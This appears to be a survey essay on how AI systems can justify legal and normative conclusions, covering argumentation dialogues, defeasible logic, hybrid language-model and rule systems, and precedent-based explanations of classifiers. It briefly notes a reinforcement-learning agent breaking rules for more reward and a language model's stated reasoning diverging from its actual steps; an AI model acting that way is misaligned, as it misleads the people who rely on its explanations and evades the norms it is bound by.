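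The grounded standard can look too strict. In an example from van Berkel and Straßer's 2022 paper, Smith ought to return a weapon he borrowed from a colleague, but he also ought to prevent the crime the colleague is planning to commit with it, and he can't do both. Both defensible views imply that he ought to do at least one of them, but they support this conclusion with different arguments, so a method that requires shared reasons doesn't accept it. That may be the wrong result if Smith only wants a verdict, but it makes more sense if he asks for a justification, because no single argument survives on both views.

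### Five open challenges

Van Berkel and Straßer describe their model as the first of its kind and end with five challenges. One is to show the questioner what kind of conflict she is facing. It may be an exception, as when medical staff may park where others may not, or a violation, as when someone who is already late must at least not be more than ten minutes late. In the erasure dialogue, the customer learns that her argument fails, but not that it fails because of a violation. *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2025) presents a calculus that represents violations, more specific norms, dilemmas and their interactions. It also distinguishes ideal obligations from sub-ideal ones. In the erasure case, the ideal obligation would presumably be to process data lawfully and the sub-ideal one to erase it, and distinguishing them would show the violation that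 the dialogue leaves out.

Another challenge is to fit the explanation to the person. A customer who knows the erasure rule but believes that the processing was lawful needs to hear about the facts rather than the rule. The explainer would have to ask questions to learn what she believes and keep track of what she has conceded. If she wrongly thinks that two duties conflict, a good explainer should show her that the company can fulfil both and let her withdraw the question or ask a better one. The present model only records that she failed to prove a conflict.

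The calculus also needs permissions and priorities, but permissions don't fit the usual definition of defence. Suppose a school requires pupils to wear ties, except on sports day, when ties are banned for everyone but prefects, who may still wear them. The prefects' permission defeats the sports-day ban, which was the only objection to the general duty. Under the usual definition, the general duty then applies again, so prefects *must* wear ties on sports day, although the school said only that they may.

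The last challenge is reasoning from cases. Doctors, ethicists and judges often argue from earlier cases and balance reasons instead of applying a norm, and van Berkel and Straßer think that explaining such conclusions requires different concepts. Researchers have begun to work on this. *Publications*, from the LoDEx research project on the logic of deontic explanations, lists a 2026 paper by Luca Redondi on an argumentation model of case-based reasoning in ethics.

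### Naming the principles behind the norms

A customer may also want to know what a norm is for. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) links norms to legal or ethical principles and ranks the principles. The paper's system, LeSAC, is for designers of autonomous vehicles, who have to show that a design complies with the law before any accident or dispute. LeSAC explains a duty by listing the norms in the argument for it and the principle behind the last of those norms. It gives the same information about an argument that defends the first, along with the ranking of the principles involved.

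In one case that LeSAC handles, a car carrying a passenger, Roger, encounters a dog on the road. Braking hard could injure Roger. The car could swerve into a street lamp, which would break the lamp, or into a tree, which would damage only the car. The principle that citizens' safety comes first while driving outranks the principle that an animal's life is worth more than property. The car therefore must not brake hard, but since Roger will be safe if it swerves, it must swerve to spare the dog. LeSAC returns the norms that lead to this result, the two principles and the fact that the first outranks the second.

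This offers more than a proof in Åqvist's systems, because it explains why the car should protect the passenger first. A ranking could also resolve the conflict over the sales records. If the principle behind the tax rule (collecting public revenue, say) outranks the one behind the erasure rule, the company must keep the records, and the explanation gives the customer the reason. She may still dispute the ranking. Yu and Lu base their ranking on "legal and ethical intuition", and LeSAC contains no argument for that ranking.

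The formal explanation of the swerve also leaves out the manufacturer's preference, which decides whether the car hits the tree or the lamp. The principle about animals and property supports both choices equally, but the manufacturer prefers the tree because damage to public property causes more trouble than damage to a car under warranty or insurance. Yu and Lu mention this preference in their ordinary-language explanation, but they say the designer needn't give details because law and public values leave the manufacturer some discretion. The owner of the wrecked car might disagree, since none of the listed norms and principles explains why it hit the tree rather than the lamp.

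Yu and Lu also disagree with van Berkel and Straßer about what form an objection should take. In LeSAC, arguments attack each other only when their conclusions conflict, as in "the company must erase" and "the company must keep", and the ranking then determines which attacks succeed. Yu and Lu reject attacks that declare a norm inapplicable regardless of priorities, because in law an opponent has to give reasons for such a claim. They would instead express the objection as a contrary norm based on a higher principle. Van Berkel and Straßer prefer attacks on norms because a clash of conclusions doesn't show which reason is at fault.

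Each view suits a different case. The customer's argument from the agreement fails because it relies on a duty that the company has already violated, so it would be false to tell her that a higher principle prevailed. In the sales records case, both norms apply to the facts, and she needs to know how they rank.

Neither system lets her challenge the facts. Yu and Lu assume that everything in the knowledge base is already accepted, and van Berkel and Straßer allow attacks only on norms. If the company's records are wrong and she did consent to the processing, she can't raise this in either system, so most of what Alexy calls external justification is still missing.

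### Arguments that nobody has entered

Surviving every attack in the framework supports a duty only against the attacks that someone can construct from the listed norms, facts and constraints. Van Berkel and Straßer require a successful dialogue to be *saturated*, meaning that the parties have made every move available to them, but those moves are also limited to the arguments that the list makes possible. A company that never added the tax law to the list can therefore win a saturated dialogue with the customer about her invoices.

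Yu and Lu show how one omission can change which obligation is justified. In their example of an accident involving a driver and a pet dog, the norms put the driver's safety first because they classify every driver as a citizen and a living being. If an AI system replaces the driver and nobody updates this classification, the same norms put the driving system's safety ahead of the dog's, and the argument survives every objection in the framework. When Yu and Lu add that an AI driver isn't alive and counts as property, the dog takes priority.

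Some arguments are less vulnerable to new norms than others, though. In the erasure case, B relies on no norm, so adding norms can never defeat it. As long as the processing was unlawful, the customer can't revive her argument from the agreement. Argument A relies on the erasure rule, so any new norm that requires the company to keep the data could produce an attack on it. The program's rejection of the customer's argument is therefore better supported than its conclusion that the company must erase the data. A customer can't tell this if the program presents both with the same confidence.

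Even a complete list of norms may not be enough to determine what a system must do. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) presents rules under which the order of norms also matters. A later duty creates an exception to an earlier prohibition that covers it, while a later prohibition completely defeats an earlier duty that falls within its scope. Suppose a manager tells a program never to erase invoices and then tells it to erase one customer's invoices. The program must erase that customer's invoices. If the manager gives the instructions in the opposite order, the program must keep those invoices. The system also needs a closure assumption, a default that treats any action that no norm mentions as either forbidden or permitted. In those cases, the program's answer comes from the default, not from anything the manager decided.

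The customer may be able to supply missing arguments, since she may know of a clause or a letter that the company has overlooked. In van Berkel and Straßer's protocol, however, she can use only arguments from the same list as the program, so the program could have constructed any objection she makes on its own. The dialogue is closer to what Habermas called monological justification than to a real discussion, and the fruit picker in the Robodebt case couldn't have used it to say that he earned all his money before June. Van Berkel and Straßer recognise this problem when they discuss fitting explanations to people, where they note that the two parties' knowledge may be incomplete and may not overlap at all.

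Letting the customer add facts and norms would help, but her silence would still prove little. The protocol in *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) uses the same move for a participant who has no information to contribute and one who doesn't want to share it, so an observer can't tell them apart. The customer might say nothing because she has no objection, because she is saving it for court, or because she has never heard of the law that would help her.

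One response is to look for a stable explanation, which no further facts can overturn. Governatori and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, study how hard it is to compute one. Stable explanations are unrelated to stable sets of arguments. Checking for stability can't reveal a law that nobody has entered into the system.

A company can at least specify what it checked. "We checked the GDPR and your agreement, but not tax law" is less impressive than "No objection survives," but it doesn't overstate the result, and it helps the customer see where to look for an argument the program missed.

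## How do rule-based systems justify a legal conclusion?

The customer in the erasure case wants an answer that no new fact can overturn. A rule-based system, which applies written rules to recorded facts, can sometimes give her one, because anyone with access to the rules can work out which new facts would change the result.

### Facts, rules and priorities

Governatori and colleagues use a version of defeasible logic, a formal system for rules that have exceptions, that also covers obligations and permissions. A program based on it needs facts, which it treats as beyond dispute, a set of rules, and a list of which rule prevails when two conflict. Most rules are defeasible, meaning that they allow exceptions. A *defeater* is a rule that can only block a conclusion. For example, a rule about pending lawsuits might be a defeater if it suspended the duty to erase someone's data without creating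 a duty to keep the data.

Suppose the company's program contains three rules: the erasure rule for unlawfully processed data, the agreement for lawfully processed data, and a tax rule that requires the company to keep tax records. Keeping data means not erasing them. The tax rule takes priority over the erasure rule. The only fact on file is that the processing was unlawful.

To derive a duty, the program must find a rule that supports the duty and applies, meaning that all its conditions hold. It then checks every rule that supports the opposite conclusion. Each of these must either have a condition that fails or be overridden by a stronger rule that applies and supports the duty. Here the erasure rule applies. The agreement does not apply because the processing was not lawful, and the tax rule does not apply because nobody has recorded that the data are tax records. The company must therefore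 erase the data.

If an employee later marks the data as tax records, the tax rule applies and no other rule overrides it. The program then derives a duty to keep the data instead of a duty to erase it. If nobody had ranked the two rules, the program would derive neither duty.

The logic also has a notation for contrary-to-duty obligations. "Process lawfully ⊗ erase" makes lawful processing obligatory and, if the company violates that duty, makes erasure obligatory too. The program keeps both duties on its list of conclusions, so the customer can see the breach, which she couldn't do in van Berkel and Straßer's dialogue. Erasure doesn't cancel the breach, so Governatori and colleagues are too generous here in describing the second duty as compensating for the violation.

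### What a trace leaves out

According to *Explanation in AI and law* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bollegala, 2020), explanation has been central to legal AI since the field began. Early expert systems typically offered a *trace*, a record of the rules they had applied and the facts that triggered them. In the erasure case, the trace would record that the company must erase the data under the erasure rule because the processing was unlawful.

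A trace reuses the inferences that produced the outcome, but it lists only the rules that fired. The tax rule didn't fire, so the trace omits it, even though the duty to erase depends as much on the tax rule failing as on the erasure rule succeeding. The customer can't tell whether the program checked for tax records or has no tax rule.

Someone who has lost a benefit or a contract can't argue with a trace of the rules a system applied. In *The Long and Winding Road*, a review of his forty years of work on argumentation, Bench-Capon contrasts an argument, which people have to take part in, with a proof, which they can only understand and admire. Rotolo and Sartor think that purely deductive models miss much of what happens in legal disputes, including competing rules, exceptions, questions of interpretation and the contest between two sides.

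A contrastive explanation can fill part of the gap. Rotolo and Sartor define it as a smallest change to the facts that would remove the conclusion, whether by deleting facts, adding them or both. In the illustration, the two such changes are deleting the unlawful processing and adding that the data are tax records. From the second, the customer learns about the exception that was missing from the trace.

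### Explanations that survive new facts

That second change also shows that the explanation is fragile, because it overturns the conclusion without anyone withdrawing a fact. Governatori and colleagues define a stable explanation to rule this out. A set of facts stably explains a duty if it meets four conditions:

1. The facts are consistent with each other.
2. None of them concerns a matter that the program's own rules decide.
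3. The duty follows from the facts and the rules.
4. The duty still follows after anyone adds further facts of this kind, as long as they don't contradict the original ones.

The explanation "the processing was unlawful" meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, because adding that the data are tax records removes the duty to erase. "The processing was unlawful and the data are not tax records" meets all four, because any added fact that triggers the tax rule or the agreement would contradict it.

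The explanation must deny the *condition* of the tax rule by saying that the data are not tax records. The second condition excludes writing "and no duty to keep the data applies" instead, because the agreement and the tax rule decide whether there is such a duty. Denying the tax rule's condition is also better for the customer, who can check whether the data are tax records but would have to take the missing duty on trust. If the program had rules about when processing is unlawful, the second condition would also affect the other half of the explanation, which would have to start further back, for example with the missing consent.

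An explanation can be stable without denying any exceptions. A later paper by Governatori, Cecilia Di Florio and others uses a simplified version of Australian credit law, in which nobody may engage in credit activities without a licence. Insolvency leads to a ban, which overrides the licence. Nothing in the example overrides the ban, so insolvency is a stable explanation of why someone may not engage in these activities. Holding a licence isn't a stable explanation of why someone may, because the holder could turn out to be insolvent.

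The later paper defines an explanation as a minimal set of arguments rather than a set of facts. The argument for erasure uses only the fact that the processing was unlawful. Recording that the data are not tax records makes the explanation stable but adds nothing to the argument, so the customer would receive the same text before and after this is recorded. A company that wants to show her that its answer is stable should therefore also list the facts that make it stable.

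Checking whether an explanation is stable is much harder than applying the rules. A program can derive all its conclusions in time polynomial in the size of the rule set, but deciding stability is co-NP-complete. A single damaging set of facts proves that an explanation is unstable, and a program can check such a set quickly once somebody has found it. Proving stability requires showing that no such set exists, and no known method does this quickly in every case.

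Twenty unrecorded facts, for instance, have about 3.5 billion possible combinations, because each could be true, false or remain unknown. A program can usually avoid trying all of them, and the three rules above pose no difficulty. But Governatori and colleagues conclude that, without shortcuts, it is not feasible in general for a system to ask people questions until it has settled their legal position.

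### PROLEG and hybrid systems

The computer scientist Ken Satoh invented PROLEG, a programming language for legal rules. As Satoh explains in *PROLEG*, a program in the language has a rule base of general rules and exceptions, and a separate fact base.

The language builds on a Japanese theory of how judges should decide when some facts remain unproven. The decision depends on who has the burden of proving each fact. If nobody proves an exception, the general rule stands. This is fair in court, where the party who would benefit from the exception had a chance to prove it. In the company's program there may be no such party, and an empty field for tax records may only mean that nobody looked for them.

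*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) gives an example from data protection. A financial institution collected personal data with people's consent and used it for marketing and other purposes. One person withdrew her consent, but the institution intended to keep processing her data. PROLEG draws its reasoning as a diagram of blocks, with a circle on each block that succeeds and a cross on each that fails. Solid arrows connect a conclusion to its conditions, and dotted arrows connect it to its exceptions. In this example the top block gets a cross, which means continued processing is unlawful. Because the diagram includes exceptions, the reader learns more from it than from a list of the rules that fired.

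People describe their problems in ordinary language, so a hybrid system uses a language model to extract the facts and a rule engine to draw the conclusion. *Data Augmented Pipeline for Legal Information Extraction and Reasoning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Deep PROLEG, which has separate modules for extracting facts, applying rules and displaying the inferences. The paper reports more than 95 percent accuracy on 5,000 cases covering four kinds of contract. However, a language model generated the cases by writing templates, such as a dispute over a garage on inherited land, and filling in names and objects. The paper also doesn't specify whether the figure measures the extracted facts or the final conclusions. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would handle accounts written by real people.

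*Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) reports a lower figure from a test on real disputes. It models a Dutch law that lets the person managing a bankrupt's estate undo transactions that harmed creditors. Suppose a director buys the company car a few months before the company goes bankrupt, and pays by cancelling a loan he claims to have made to it. The sale can be undone if it was a voluntary legal act, it harmed the creditors, and both the company and the director knew or should have known that it would harm them.

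Boven and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. A language model supplied the dates and yes-or-no answers the rules need. For the three hardest questions, about voluntariness, harm and knowledge, the model could also consult earlier judgments.

The system reached the right verdict in six or seven of ten cases, depending on the language model and the number of judgments it received. Most of the cases came from a journal that publishes legally interesting judgments, so they were harder than average. Boven and colleagues did not test the language models without the rules, so the result doesn't show whether the rule engine helped.

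### Where errors enter

The rule engine applies its rules correctly, so mistakes must come from the facts or the rules. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026), a hybrid system made two errors on a logistics contract, and the language model caused both. It chose the wrong clause in one case and passed on incomplete facts in the other.

The main weakness in the Dutch study was judging knowledge. At most 16 percent of the points about knowledge that a language model marked as true were true according to the court's judgment. In one case, all three models found that the debtor's knowledge was unproven, so the rule engine wrongly concluded that the transaction could stand. The court had treated the knowledge as established because the other side hadn't sufficiently disputed it. Boven and colleagues note that this was hard to infer from the description the models received.

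One of the models also made a mistake in its written explanation. The law presumes knowledge for certain transactions in the year before bankruptcy, and the model applied this presumption to a transaction from 2005, although the bankruptcy was in 2009. The rule engine compared the dates and correctly rejected the presumption, but the explanation stayed the same, so it contradicted the reasoning behind the verdict. A hybrid system can prevent this by generating its explanation from the rules it applied, as PROLEG does, rather than from the language model's notes.

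Results on American tax law show how much it matters who writes the rules. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, reproduce figures from an earlier study of how often a system calculates the exact tax that someone owes. The hybrid systems were allowed to abstain when the generated code failed a check:

| How GPT-5 worked | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
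| Answered directly | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Translated the case and the statute into code | 53% | 13% | 34% |
| Translated the case, with rules written by people | 50% | 2% | 48% |

Across five models, the human-written rules reduced wrong answers to between 1 and 7 percent. With these rules, GPT-5 left nearly half the cases open, but a taxpayer can take an open case to an accountant and may not notice a wrong bill. Kordjamshidi and colleagues then changed figures in the cases and statutes so that models could not rely on having seen the test before. They found that hybrid systems performed better after the changes than language models alone.

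Language models that write the rules can change the law in small ways. For *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?*, legal experts examined rules that a version of ChatGPT had drafted from Article 6 of the GDPR, which lists the grounds for lawful processing. One rule held that consent is not freely given if a company makes an unnecessary service conditional on it. Under the GDPR, this is one consideration among several, and it is a matter of degree. Another rule left out the requirement that processing before a contract happen at the customer's request. A program would apply these flawed rules without error and print a tidy trace. The drafts also varied between runs. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) found similar instability when older models encoded an insurance policy. GPT-4o averaged 60 percent accuracy over ten trials, and the quality of its rules varied between trials.

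A separate rule engine isn't always the most accurate option, either. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared one with a language model that reasons in a formal style but draws its own conclusions, and the language model was more accurate. Its stated reasoning may be less faithful, though, since nothing forces such a model to follow the steps it writes down. Nguyen and Satoh (2024) propose a similar arrangement, Soft PROLEG, in which diagrams of legal inferences guide a language model's answer. With a rule engine, a person who disputes the result can at least find the fact or rule that produced it.

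### Rules for an agent that learns

Rules can also restrain a system that was not built to reason about norms. In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and it will break a rule if doing so earns more. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) adds a separate module that contains the rules. For each available action, the module determines which obligations and prohibitions would apply and counts how many the action would violate. It then restricts the agent to the actions with the fewest violations. Alternatively, during training, the module can let the agent choose any action but penalize it for choosing one outside this set.

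Neufeld and van Berkel demonstrate this with a simulated taxi. A passenger asks it to drive east to her hotel, but because of a hurricane it drives west towards a shelter. When she demands an explanation, the module first lists the facts, the duties and the number of violations for each direction, then gives a trace. A hurricane counts as an emergency, and in an emergency the taxi must be somewhere safe. Since it isn't, it must head for safety, and the shelter is to the west. The trace also records that the taxi is failing in its duty to take her to her destination.

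East, west and north all tie for the fewest violations, so the module compares the values behind the violated norms. Its designers ranked safety above duty to the passenger. Going west serves safety and going east or north doesn't, so west is the only direction left. This is a good answer to "why west rather than east?", because it includes the reasons for going east and shows what outweighed them. (To create the conflict, Neufeld and van Berkel removed a rule that would have released the taxi from its duty to the passenger in an emergency.)

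However, the module uses the ranking of values only to break ties. If going east violated two norms and going west violated three, the module would send the taxi east into the hurricane, no matter how highly the designers ranked safety. The explanation would give the correct number of violations, but few passengers would accept it as a justification.

When the module leaves several actions available, the agent picks the one it expects to bring the most reward. The explanation can then show why the action was allowed, but not why the agent preferred it to the others. A trained agent may also violate a norm now to avoid more violations later. Neufeld and van Berkel leave explanations of such behaviour for future work.

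Following the rules made the taxi less likely to deliver its passenger. In 100 test runs without the module, it delivered the passenger 98 percent of the time. With the module, it did so only 55 percent of the time, partly because it waited so long in safe places that the simulation ended. However, it no longer failed to head for safety when it had to, a failure that had occurred about seven times per run without the module.

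### Words that no rule settles

The taxi's rules define a safe place exactly, as the shelter, or home if there is no risk of flooding. But legal rules often use words like "reasonable" without specifying how they apply to a new case. Lawyers call such terms *open-textured*. The GDPR, for example, requires a company to erase unlawfully processed data "without undue delay". A programmer could replace this with thirty days, which would make the trace precise. But if a customer suffered harm on day twenty and asked why the company needed so long, the trace would show only the limit that the programmer chose, not a reason for the delay.

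Even a rule that seems exact can require a choice. To apply the Dutch presumption about the year before bankruptcy, Boven and colleagues had to decide which day falls one year before 29 February, and they chose 28 February. The statute doesn't specify the day, so their choice could determine whether the presumption applies to a transaction.

Rules can handle some questions of meaning. The Italian penal code punishes anyone who causes the death of a "man" (*uomo*). Rotolo and Sartor represent the ordinary reading, adult male, as one argument and the constitutional principle of equality as a stronger argument for including everyone. The program can then show why killing a woman is also homicide under this article. This works because there are two clear readings and almost every court agrees on which to choose. "Reasonable" has no comparable list of readings, since it depends on many circumstances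 that vary in degree.

In the Dutch system, the rules therefore treat each open-textured term as a yes-or-no question to be answered from outside the rules. Boven and colleagues hoped that earlier judgments would help the language models answer, but supplying five or ten of them made no clear difference to accuracy. The judgments did give readers something to check, and in one case GPT-5.5 cited a judgment that the court had also cited.

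In the same case, two models drew opposite conclusions from another earlier judgment. A bank had made a mistake, and someone had passed the money on to a third party. Gemini 3.5 Flash reasoned that this payment left less for the other creditors, as in the earlier judgment. GPT-5.5 thought the earlier judgment was different because the payment here only corrected the bank's mistake, and the court agreed that creditors were not harmed. Boven and colleagues consider both positions defensible. The rule engine would receive only "yes" from one model and "no" from the other, and its trace would be equally orderly either way.

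## How can earlier decisions justify a new one?

A judge deciding whether a company erased data "without undue delay" can look at earlier decisions in similar cases. In common law countries such as England and the United States, she may have to follow them. But no two cases are alike, so she needs to know which differences allow her to decide differently. Horty (2025) addresses this with the *reason model* of precedent.

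### Ranking reasons

The model describes a case by its *factors*, which are facts that favour one side or the other. A decided case also has an outcome and a reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines the reason as a set of factors for the winning side that the judge considers sufficient for the outcome, given all the factors on the losing side. The judge therefore ranks the reason above the opposing factors in that case. Later judges may decide as they like, as long as they don't rank one set of factors above another that an earlier judge ranked higher.

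Suppose that courts have decided two cases about slow erasure, one against a clinic and one against a bookshop, and that a member is now suing her gym:

| Case | For the customer | For the company | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | health data, reminder | scattered copies | customer | health data |
| Bookshop | reminder | scattered copies | company | scattered copies |
| Gym | health data | scattered copies | ? | ? |

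"Reminder" means that the customer wrote again to ask for erasure, and "scattered copies" means that the company had to search many systems for the data. The gym relies on the bookshop case, where the copies were also scattered and the company won. But the only factor in favor of the bookshop's customer was a reminder, so that judge never compared scattered copies with health data. The judge in the clinic case did compare them, and ranked health data higher. A decision for the gym would reverse that ranking, so the precedents *force* a decision for the member.

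The member never sent a reminder, so her case is weaker than the clinic patient's. This makes no difference, because the clinic judge didn't rely on the reminder. If he had given "health data and a reminder" as his reason, the gym's judge would be free to decide either way. Under an alternative called the *a fortiori* or *result* model, the gym's judge would be free whatever reason the clinic judge gave, because a judge is bound only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the old one.

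Now suppose the gym was also recovering from a cyberattack. No attack occurred in either precedent, so the judge may *distinguish* the clinic case and decide for the gym. Her reason must include the attack, since citing "scattered copies" alone would still contradict the clinic judge's decision. She may instead decide for the member.

If she decides for the gym, the reason she gives affects later cases. If she cites only the attack, an attack outranks health data in later cases. If she cites both the attack and the scattered copies, a company that was attacked but kept all its data in one place can't rely on her decision.

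In the version without the attack, the judge can show the member a comparison that another judge has already made. In the version with the attack, the judge can use the model to show only that the precedents permit a decision for the gym, and still has to explain why an attack should excuse the delay.

### From a family to a robot

Lawyers more often think of precedents as creating rules that later courts can adjust. Horty gives the example of a family. Jo lets her daughter Emma stay up to watch television because Emma is nine, although she hasn't finished her dinner. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks his father Jack if he can stay up too. Max hasn't finished his dinner or his homework, and Jack refuses because of the homework. On the usual view, Jo made a rule that children of nine or over may stay up, and Jack added an exception for unfinished homework.

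Joseph Raz, building on the work of A. W. B. Simpson, argued that an earlier rule still restricts a court that can rewrite it, because the court may only narrow the rule, and the narrower rule must still support the earlier decisions. Jack could therefore narrow Jo's rule, but he couldn't have limited it to children who had finished their dinner, because Emma hadn't. Horty proves that these two conditions allow exactly the same decisions as the reason model. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, he argues that courts are best understood as building a shared ranking of reasons, not as making and changing rules.

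At a seminar recorded by Ciabattoni and colleagues, Canavotto, Horty and Pacuit proposed a robot childminder. It could learn its norms from decisions like these. Suppose Jo and Jack leave it in charge. If Emma again leaves her dinner unfinished and asks to stay up, Jo's decision requires the robot to say yes, and it can tell Jack why. If Emma has a fever, neither parent has decided whether a fever matters more than being nine, so the robot should phone them, and their answer becomes a new precedent.

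The order of the parents' decisions matters. If Emma had asked Jack first and he had refused because of the dinner, Jo would have had to refuse in the same situation. Horty claims only that precedent is a sensible way to combine people's values into one ranking, not that it is the only or best way.

### Vague terms

The clinic case concerned health data. A judge may next have to consider the home address of a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband. No precedent settles whether a home address outweighs scattered copies, so the basic reason model leaves the judge free to decide either way, even though slow erasure could be just as dangerous here.

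In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty defend a hierarchical version of the model, in which *intermediate factors* stand between concrete facts and the question the court has to answer. The clinic judge might have reasoned in two steps, first that health data create a serious risk of harm, and then that this risk outweighs scattered copies. The clinic case would then apply to the woman if her address also creates a serious risk of harm. Courts can gradually settle what counts as a serious risk, and with it what counts as undue delay, without defining either term.

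Bench-Capon, in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, objects that the hierarchy changes which decisions the precedents force. It settles some cases that would otherwise be open and leaves others open that would otherwise be settled. He thinks intermediate factors are invaluable for explaining a decision but should not bind later courts. The address example partly supports his caution. The clinic judge may have been thinking of embarrassment, not violence, and a broad label like "serious risk" can bind later judges to a comparison he never considered. But without the label, the woman would have to argue her case as if no similar case had been decided.

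### Training data as precedents

A machine-learning classifier also learns from earlier cases, such as past loan applications and their outcomes. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, use these training data as precedents to argue for the classifier's output. Their method needs the training data, the output and which outcome each feature favours, but not access to the classifier itself. It uses the result model, which suits training data because they rarely include reasons for the outcomes.

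Their example comes from American law on trade secrets. A defendant bribed one of the owner's employees to obtain a secret. The owner had taken security measures but had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, and anyone could have worked it out by taking the product apart. Suppose the classifier's output is "misuse". The program looks for a precedent with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible, and then defends it against objections:

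1. The program cites a case in which the defendant had deceived the owner. The owner had taken security measures there too, but had disclosed the secret, and the information was obtainable elsewhere. The court found misuse.
2. An objector replies that nobody deceived the owner in the new case. The program answers that bribery can take the place of deception, since both are questionable ways to get a secret.
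3. The objector points out that the new product could be taken apart. The program answers that this resembles the information being obtainable elsewhere.
4. The objector cites a case in which a defendant had bribed an employee and still won. The program answers that, once both substitutions are accepted, the deception case matches the new one completely and so is the better precedent.

The program can also argue that one difference cancels out another, or compare features that vary by degree, such as how many outsiders knew the secret. It uses Dung's argument framework. The program has explained the output if it can answer every objection.

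However, the program can always justify its output this way, as long as the data contain a usable precedent with a matching outcome. When it has no good answer to a difference, the rules let it reply that the difference doesn't matter. Prakken and Ratsma admit that such a justification is weak, but they think the dialogue is still useful because it shows what someone would have to accept for the output to be right. In the trade secrets case, that is mainly the claim that bribery is as bad as deception, which the basic method has no argument for. Prakken and Ratsma suggest adding arguments from the values behind the law, such as a preference for honesty over competition.

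### What the experiments found

Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on three public datasets. Mushroom describes mushroom samples that are either edible or possibly poisonous, Churn records which customers of a telecom company cancelled their subscriptions, and Admission contains exam scores and other details of applicants to master's programmes. They took each case in turn as the new one and used all the others as possible precedents:

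| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Average number of best precedents for a case | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| Cases with a precedent that has no relevant differences | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Cases that don't conflict with another case | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |

The method usually found dozens of precedents that it couldn't rank against each other, so the choice of which to show was fairly arbitrary. In over 90% of cases, it could cite a precedent with no relevant differences, which left almost nothing to discuss. The dialogue was more useful with smaller collections. When Prakken and Ratsma cut Churn to 500 cases, 189 required a real exchange about differences. Across three collections of 500, there was only one case where every best precedent needed the empty reply that a difference doesn't matter.

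They also used the method on actual classifiers' predictions, including wrong ones. On the full Churn data, 96.9 percent of the correct predictions had a precedent with no relevant differences, but so did 93.5 percent of the wrong ones. A customer who sees such a precedent therefore learns almost nothing about whether the company's prediction about her is correct. On Admission the gap was much larger, at 95.1 against 68.8 percent, so a missing precedent would be a useful warning that the prediction may be wrong.

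Conflicts between past cases were more informative for the Churn dataset. The best classifier's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.89 on cases without a conflict and 0.72 on cases with one. Prakken and Ratsma therefore suggest telling users when the past cases conflict and showing them cases with the opposite outcome.

They didn't test whether people understand the explanations, and they doubt that a comparison of 22 mushroom features is easy to follow. They also mention an experiment in which people saw decisions as less just when the explanations were case-based than when they were of other kinds. They say this may be because people understood the case-based explanations better.

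### Precedents that conflict

More than half of the Churn cases conflict with another case. For example, one customer stayed even though every feature that points towards leaving was at least as strong for her as for another customer who left. Such conflicts are unsurprising because customers differ in ways that the company doesn't record. Removing 798 cases, about 11 percent, makes the collection consistent, but those customers really did stay or leave, and removing their cases doesn't show that anything was wrong with the data.

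Courts deal with conflicts between precedents by considering who made each decision and when. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds courts and the order of their decisions to a formal model of precedent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) uses such a model to represent which precedents bind which courts. For example, a UK Supreme Court decision can bind the High Court, but not the other way round. A precedent can lose its force if a court with the power to overrule it does so, or if the judges who decided it ignored a binding precedent.

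Training data rarely show which decisions have more authority. A trainee's loan decision may count as much as one by the head of the credit department, and nobody has the job of overruling either. Courts and companies may also have to decide new cases before anyone has resolved the conflicts between old ones, a problem Canavotto addresses in *Reasoning with Inconsistent Precedents* (2025).

### Precedents that are unjust

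A set of earlier decisions can be consistent and still be unfair. Suppose a firm has spent years rejecting job applicants who have young children, and trains a classifier on those decisions. The classifier rejects a mother, and the system justifies this by citing another mother with similar qualifications whom the firm rejected. The firm has treated like cases alike, but the new applicant has no reason to accept the decision, because the firm shouldn't have rejected the earlier applicant either.

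Prakken and Ratsma's method would make it hard to see the injustice of counting young children against an applicant. An objector can distinguish the cited case only by pointing to differences between the two applicants. Both have young children, so she can't raise this as a difference, and the program never has to give a reason for counting it against them.

The prejudice may even have come from the method. In their experiments, Prakken and Ratsma set the direction of each feature automatically, based on its correlation with the outcome. Having children correlates with rejection in the firm's data, so the program would treat it as a factor in favour of rejection. Prakken and Ratsma warn of a related problem when features depend on each other. For example, a purple colour might correlate with being edible, although it is a good sign only in large mushrooms.

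Someone therefore has to decide which facts count as factors and which side they favour, and that decision needs its own justification. In the common law, lawyers argue about it in each case. Researchers have started to use language models to find factors in legal texts, and *Factores, precedentes e inteligencia artificial*, a dialogue with Horty, lists a 2024 paper on this by Gray and colleagues. A language model could find "has young children" in a thousand rejection letters, but the firm would still have to show that this was a legitimate reason to reject anyone.

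Bad precedents are easier to correct under the reason model because its judges state their reasons. If a manager had written "rejected because she has young children", a later applicant could challenge that reason directly, and someone with authority could overrule the decision. A firm that wants to justify decisions by precedent could copy this part of the common law too, by recording the reasons for past decisions and giving someone the power to strike out the bad ones.

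### Similarity may not be the classifier's reason

Even a fair and relevant precedent may be unrelated to how the classifier reached its output. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that their explanation can differ completely from how the classifier works. The rejected mother might receive an argument about her exam results when the classifier had mainly used her postcode.

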